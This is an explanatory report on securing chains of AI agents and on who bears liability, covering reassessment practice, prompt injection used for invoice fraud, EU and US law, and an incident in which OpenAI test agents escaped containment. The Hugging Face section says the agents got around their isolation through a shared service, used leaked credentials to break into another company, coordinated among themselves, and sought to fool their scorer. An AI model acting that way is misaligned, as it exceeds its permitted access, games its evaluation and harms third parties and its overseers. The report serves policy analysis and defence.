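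The case also shows a weakness in severity ratings. A briefing for the responsible minister rated the breach as low impact and said it had no regulatory implications, though the government was planning a new AI regulator less than two months later. The low rating was reasonable if severity depends on the data lost, but the breach also showed that an outsider could run instructions on a government server.

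The government accepted all 18 recommendations from its rapid review on 10 November. It did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese had said the investigation would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, but the public still has no official answer.

One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering both misaligned behaviour (actions the developer did not intend) and cyber incidents involving agents. Another is to explore legal protections for people who promptly report incidents and near misses. Albanese described the reporting as mandatory, but the government doesn't plan to introduce the legislation until 2027. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and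 Anthropic acknowledged at the October hearings that they could choose whether to notify. Both said they would welcome a legal duty.

### Changes that call for new tests

An assessment describes the agents as they were when the assessor tested them. Five kinds of change can make part of it out of date:

| Change | What may no longer be true | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new version of an old one | The agent's reach and input sources | Check the tool's code and description, test its permissions and outbound access, and plant instructions in its replies |
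| A wider permission | The worst possible loss | Try the new permission with the agent's credentials, recalculate the reach of every upstream agent, and test any newly possible forbidden outcomes |
| A new model | Every measured attack success rate | Repeat the ordinary tasks, the attacks on each agent that uses the model, and the tests of the whole chain |
| A new upstream agent | Who can influence the agents below it | Redraw the map and send marked instructions from the new agent to the end of the chain |
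| A new source of content | The list of untrusted inputs | Plant attacks in that source and follow any that succeed down the chain |

A new model calls for the most testing, because a clean result with the old model provides little evidence about its replacement. The testers should also develop fresh attacks, since the old attacks may have relied on weaknesses the new model doesn't have. Relying on limits outside the model reduces this work. The bank will reject a payment above $500 whichever model C uses, so the manufacturer doesn't have to test that limit again.

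The owner of an affected agent may not hear about a change upstream. Suppose the sales department adds Agent D, which summarises messages from the company's website and puts them in B's queue. Nobody has changed B or C, but any visitor to the website can now try to influence a payment. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any agent that isn't on it. If the queue enforces that rule, D can't write to it until someone registers D, and the registration can prompt the new tests.

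Other changes happen without anyone at the company making a decision. A model supplier may update a model under the same name, or a supplier's website may add a public comment section that B then reads. The manufacturer can ask for a fixed model version and compare the current models, tools and permissions with the assessed ones every day. It will still miss changes such as the new comment section, so it also needs to reassess on a regular schedule. There is no good evidence yet on how often, but it should reassess an agent that can spend money more often than one that only drafts text.

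An incident also calls for reassessment before the agents resume work. The agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a companion to STPA that examines why a system's controls allowed a loss. For the $480 payment, the analysts would ask how the email hijacked A, why the clerk approved the account, and what the approval screen showed. The testers should then add that email to their test attacks and run it many times against the repaired system.

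## Why this is infrastructure security and what product liability adds

Securing agents A, B and C has so far been the manufacturer's job. It maps what they can reach, limits C's payments and keeps the logs, although it didn't make the language model that follows instructions in a stranger's email. A manager there might reasonably ask why the company that sold the model isn't responsible.

Under infrastructure security, whoever runs the connected systems has a duty to prevent harm, as the operator of a telephone network or power grid does. Product liability makes whoever sells a defective product pay for the harm it causes. A country can use both, but they put pressure on different companies and cover different losses.

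### The argument for infrastructure security

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners consider AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" that belong in existing security frameworks. They think an agent's autonomy can amplify familiar threats, so they see more need for those frameworks.

This is advice on how an organisation should manage its own risks. The broader argument, that society should rely mainly on securing connected systems and not on claims against vendors, has five premises:

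1. An agent's exposure depends mostly on what its operator connects it to.
2. A chain of agents can cause harm even if no single part is defective.
3. The harm can fall on outsiders.
4. Many companies use the same models and tools, so they can fail at the same time.
5. Compensation comes only after the damage.

The manufacturer's map supports the premise about connections. A could do nothing to the company's money if B didn't read its queue, even with the same model and instructions. But vendors also choose many connections. ServiceNow's default settings, for example, put agents in one team. The premise is therefore strong for a company that builds its own agents and weaker for one that buys a product and keeps the default settings.

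The agencies also support the idea that a chain can fail without a defective part. In their scenario of agents that keep handing tasks to each other, they attribute the failures "not [to] a single bug" but to how the system is connected and acts on its own. The model itself may be a defective part because it follows instructions from strangers, but the manufacturer couldn't remove that weakness by buying a different model, since attackers in the Gray Swan competition hijacked every one they tried. Whether or not a court would call the model defective, the practical remedy is to change what the agents can do to each other.

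Shared models make the size of the worst loss harder to predict. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000 to a hijacked agent. If the failures are independent, about ten companies lose a total of around $1 million in a typical year. If one flaw in a shared model causes all the failures, the companies lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. The average annual loss is the same, but a vendor that suddenly owes $100 million may go bankrupt before it pays anyone.

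Real agents fall between these extremes. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, but companies connect their agents in different ways, so the same attack would cause a payment at one company and have no effect at another. A shared supplier can also fix a flaw for all its customers at once, which is an argument for putting some of the duty on suppliers.

Money can replace a lost payment, but it can't make stolen records private again, so compensation can't replace prevention. Liability can still encourage prevention, because a vendor that expects to pay for future damage has a reason to prevent it now.

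Harm to outsiders supports the argument less than it seems to, because operators have little financial reason to prevent losses that others will bear. Leaving security to operators could therefore leave outsiders badly protected. Someone needs to have a duty towards them, and an attack in July 2026 showed how unclear that duty is.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. The test required each agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and, for this test, separate from one another.

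The agents got around both restrictions through a shared service that supplied them with software. They reached the internet on 8 July and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into part of Hugging Face's live systems, read internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, although agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

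*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to carry out. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and some took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The attack didn't improve their scores because the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to get past.

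Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and accepted free use of its models but no payment. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they acknowledge that these agents were often unreliable. These limits matter more for the exact numbers than for the main finding, which OpenAI's own account supports.

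The known damage to Hugging Face's customers was small. According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test. But Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and work with outside investigators, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI reported that the agents had also accessed four accounts on four other services, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*.

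### Who could have prevented it

OpenAI had the most opportunities to intervene. It acknowledges in its technical report that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to the security test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

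The people who handled the July crash didn't understand why the messages between agents mattered, so information that one team had in May didn't help another team in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. That judgement benefits from hindsight, but stopping a test does much less harm than breaking into another company.

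Others could have made the attack harder. Hugging Face's software for processing datasets had flaws, which the company fixed afterwards. The JFrog software service that OpenAI was using had flaws that nobody had reported. Some Hugging Face users had published their own credentials. But only OpenAI could have known that its agents were looking for a way in, or stopped all of them.

Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, said that constantly monitoring agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). He has an obvious interest in blaming OpenAI, but OpenAI later ran the automatic review from its products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI therefore already had a useful control that it wasn't applying to the test.

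Much of this supports the infrastructure argument, because OpenAI's remedies include stricter separation of systems, fewer permissions and several independent controls, all ordinary security practices. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend, and an operator that rents a model usually can't retrain it.

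The case is good evidence that one company's agents can harm another company that never agreed to the risk. It leaves open how to divide responsibility between a model maker and an operator, because OpenAI was both. The agents also exploited real software flaws, so the case isn't an example of harm without a defective part.

### The case for making vendors pay

The vendor of an AI agent controls its model and default settings. Customers can test the agent, but they usually can't inspect the model or see how the vendor trained it. The vendor may also replace the model without asking them. Even the AIRQ researchers couldn't verify most of the defences that vendors claimed. Buyers can't reward vendors for making safe products if they can't tell which products are safe, so competition alone may not improve security.

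Vendors may design a product differently if they could have to pay for the losses it causes. Suppose a vendor sells a payment agent to 1,000 companies with human approval off by default, and 10 of them lose $9,400 each per year as a result. Turning approval on by default would prevent these losses but cost the vendor $50,000 a year in support calls and lost sales.

| Who pays for the fraud | Vendor's yearly cost with approval off | Vendor's yearly cost with approval on |
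|---|---|---|
| The customers | $0 | $50,000 |
| The vendor | $94,000 | $50,000 |

If customers pay for the fraud, the vendor saves money by leaving approval off, even though everyone together would be $44,000 better off with it on. Making the vendor pay gives it a reason to switch approval on for all 1,000 customers, so protection doesn't depend on each customer's security manager finding the setting.

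Outsiders have an even stronger claim on the vendor, because they can't change the settings, choose another product or negotiate a contract. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that the economist Alex Tabarrok calls the costs that an AI company's test imposes on third parties "a classic externality". Making the responsible company pay for such costs is a standard remedy.

A vendor can't see everything its customers do. If it had to cover every fraudulent payment, customers would have less reason to set payment limits, and the vendor might raise prices or remove useful functions. A sensible rule would make each company pay for the weaknesses it is best placed to fix. The vendor would be liable for unsafe defaults, and the customer for connecting the agent to a bank account without a payment limit.

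### What the EU Directive covers

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products*, treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether the customer installs them or uses them over the internet. To establish liability, an injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was at fault.

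Only natural persons, meaning people rather than companies, have a right to compensation. They can claim for:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work

The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own. If a hijacked agent on a home computer deletes the owner's photographs, the owner can claim the cost of recovering them, though there may be no loss to claim if the owner has a free backup. If the agent sends the photographs to a stranger without deleting them, the owner would have to use data protection law or another kind of claim.

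**Poor cybersecurity can make a product defective.** A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can consider security vulnerabilities and the effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the product. A vendor that expects customers to connect its agent to their email therefore couldn't defend the agent only by showing that it was safe on its own. A printed warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

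It is unclear whether a weakness to prompt injection would count as a defect. A vendor could argue that the public can't expect complete protection when experts say nobody can provide it. But a claimant could point to precautions that do exist, such as having the agent ask before deleting files. The "development risk" defence would probably fail, because it applies when the state of scientific knowledge made a defect impossible to discover. Security researchers have known about prompt injection for years, and the defence doesn't cover a problem just because it is hard to fix.

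If a vulnerability makes a product defective, the vendor owes the injured person full compensation even if a criminal exploited it. A court can reduce the amount if the injured person was negligent, for instance by not installing a security update. A vendor that still controls its software can also be liable for failing to supply the security updates the product needs.

The agent's vendor and the maker of a defective component can both be liable for the whole loss, so an injured person doesn't have to work out which was more to blame. A company that sells a product containing free open-source software can be liable for defects in that software, even if the volunteers who wrote it aren't. None of these parties can take away the injured person's rights by contract.

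The European Parliament and Council also made it easier to prove a claim against a company that holds all the evidence. A court can order the company to disclose relevant information, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it probably caused the damage. The claimant doesn't have to explain the AI system's inner workings.

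The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) and Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, says after 9 December, which Reed Smith reports was later corrected. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a software update that substantially modifies an older agent can turn it into a new product, which would bring it under the new rules.

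EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Reed Smith found the following position less than four months before the deadline:

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
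| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The national laws should be similar, because the Directive generally forbids stricter or weaker rules. It does permit some differences. For example, Finland plans to keep its existing rule that denies companies the development risk defence. Finland and Sweden have also drafted wording that may make it easier to presume a defect, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows that.

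### EU duties that apply before any damage

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that make connected hardware and software to design their products securely and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The Act generally leaves stand-alone cloud services to other laws, so it may cover an agent program that a company installs but not a model that the company rents over the internet.

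NIS2, an EU directive on the security of networks and information systems, mainly puts duties on operators. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and some kinds of manufacturing. They must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. An organisation covered by NIS2 would have trouble justifying an unassessed agent that could spend its money.

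Regulators enforce both laws, mainly with orders and fines, and neither law guarantees compensation to a company that loses money. But both affect compensation claims, because under the product liability Directive, breaching a mandatory safety requirement, which can include a cybersecurity requirement, can lead a court to presume a defect.

Product rules can also apply before anyone suffers a loss, as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act do. NIS2 regulates the organisation that connects the product to other systems, so the EU uses both the product approach and the infrastructure approach.

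### Negligence and product claims in the United States

The United States has no close equivalent to the EU Directive, and the rules on compensation vary by state. In a negligence claim, the injured party generally has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, that the defendant didn't take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. A strict product liability claim requires proof of a defective product but not of carelessness, and American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

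Under American law, a company can bring either kind of claim, which the EU Directive doesn't allow. But many states limit claims for purely financial losses under the economic loss rule. Courts usually expect businesses to deal with such losses in their contracts.

A negligence claim by Hugging Face could focus on OpenAI's decisions. The Mondaq article argues that switching off safeguards and running powerful models without adequate containment begins to look like a lack of reasonable care, and the missed warnings in June and July would strengthen that argument. A product liability claim seems harder, because OpenAI hadn't sold the main research model to anyone and Hugging Face wasn't its user.

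Criminal law is also unsettled. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but it generally requires intent, and no person at OpenAI intended this attack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's liability for an agent that acts alone as an open question.

Schneier on Security asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI, and compares the attack with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet after a student released it in 1988. An appeals court upheld the student's conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. That reasoning is less helpful against OpenAI, since its staff didn't intend the access either.

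British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause serious cyber harm. Parliament passed the relevant law, the Computer Misuse Act, in 1990, long before AI agents could find and exploit vulnerabilities by themselves.

A negligence case about an agent would probably depend on what a reasonably careful company would have done. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard to become the usual measure of this, even if NIST calls it voluntary. They also expect government buyers to require it and insurers to use it when deciding whom to cover. A company could then find it expensive to ignore the standard.

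This is a prediction, and NIST hasn't finished its standards for agents. Following a standard also wouldn't guarantee success in court. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although few tug owners supplied them. A court could similarly decide that common practice among companies with agents is too careless. Until NIST finishes its standards, a claimant could use the six agencies' guidance as evidence that a company should have known about a risk.

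Small companies may find a demanding standard hard to meet. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST against assuming that everyone has the resources of a very large technology company. If courts adopted a standard written for large companies, a small vendor could be negligent for omitting a control it couldn't afford. That risk could deter it from selling an agent that makes payments.

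### Who pays for the fraudulent invoice

Suppose the manufacturer is in the EU and its agents pay the false invoice for $9,400 before it introduces the approval step. The manufacturer built the agents itself, rents the language model from one company and uses a currency-conversion tool from another. The attack came by email and did not involve the tool.

| Company | What it should do to prevent such losses | Where a legal duty could come from | Does it clearly have to cover the $9,400? |
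|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Make the model resist attacks, test new versions and explain their limits | Its contract, and EU product rules where they apply | No |
| Tool supplier | Secure the tool and tell customers if someone compromises it | Its contract, and the Cyber Resilience Act if the tool falls within it | No, because the attack didn't use its tool |
| Manufacturer, as operator | Limit and check payments, and test the chain of agents | NIS2 if it is large enough and in a listed sector | Nobody has to repay it, so it bears the loss |

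The manufacturer can't claim under the product liability Directive because it is a company. A self-employed person who lost the same $9,400 couldn't claim either, because a purely financial loss isn't enough. The manufacturer could sue the fraudster, but would have to find them first. If the manufacturer sued the bank, the bank could reply that it followed a valid instruction from its customer's own account.

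The remaining option is the manufacturer's contract with the model maker, but suppliers' standard terms often limit their liability. The model maker could also argue that it never promised a model immune to malicious text, and that the manufacturer chose to let one model's output lead to a payment without a person checking it. So if every component worked as its supplier had promised, no other company is clearly bound to cover the loss.

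If the currency tool had carried the attack, the manufacturer could point to a specific failure, and it would have a claim if the supplier had promised to keep the tool secure. That claim could still be worth less than the loss if the contract capped the supplier's liability at, for example, one month's fees.

The manufacturer could also face a claim, because under the Directive a company that develops a product for its own use can count as the product's maker. Suppose a hijacked B sent a harmful file to a self-employed supplier and the file destroyed family photographs on the supplier's computer. The supplier could try to claim from the manufacturer without having to prove carelessness. If the file destroyed only business records, the Directive wouldn't cover the loss.

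An outside company is in a similar position to the manufacturer. Hugging Face couldn't use the Directive to recover the cost of its investigation, even if the agents had come from a product on sale in the EU. It also had no contract with OpenAI that obviously covered an attack. It would have to rely on negligence or another claim under national law, and a court might not compensate it for purely financial losses.

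The manufacturer can reduce this gap before it connects an agent to a bank account. It can ask suppliers to accept liability for compromised tools and unsafe defaults, and to report security incidents within a fixed time. It should also ask its insurer, in writing, whether the policy covers a payment that the manufacturer's own agent made with valid permission. If it doesn't, the manufacturer will probably have to bear such a loss itself, up to the bank's limit on C.
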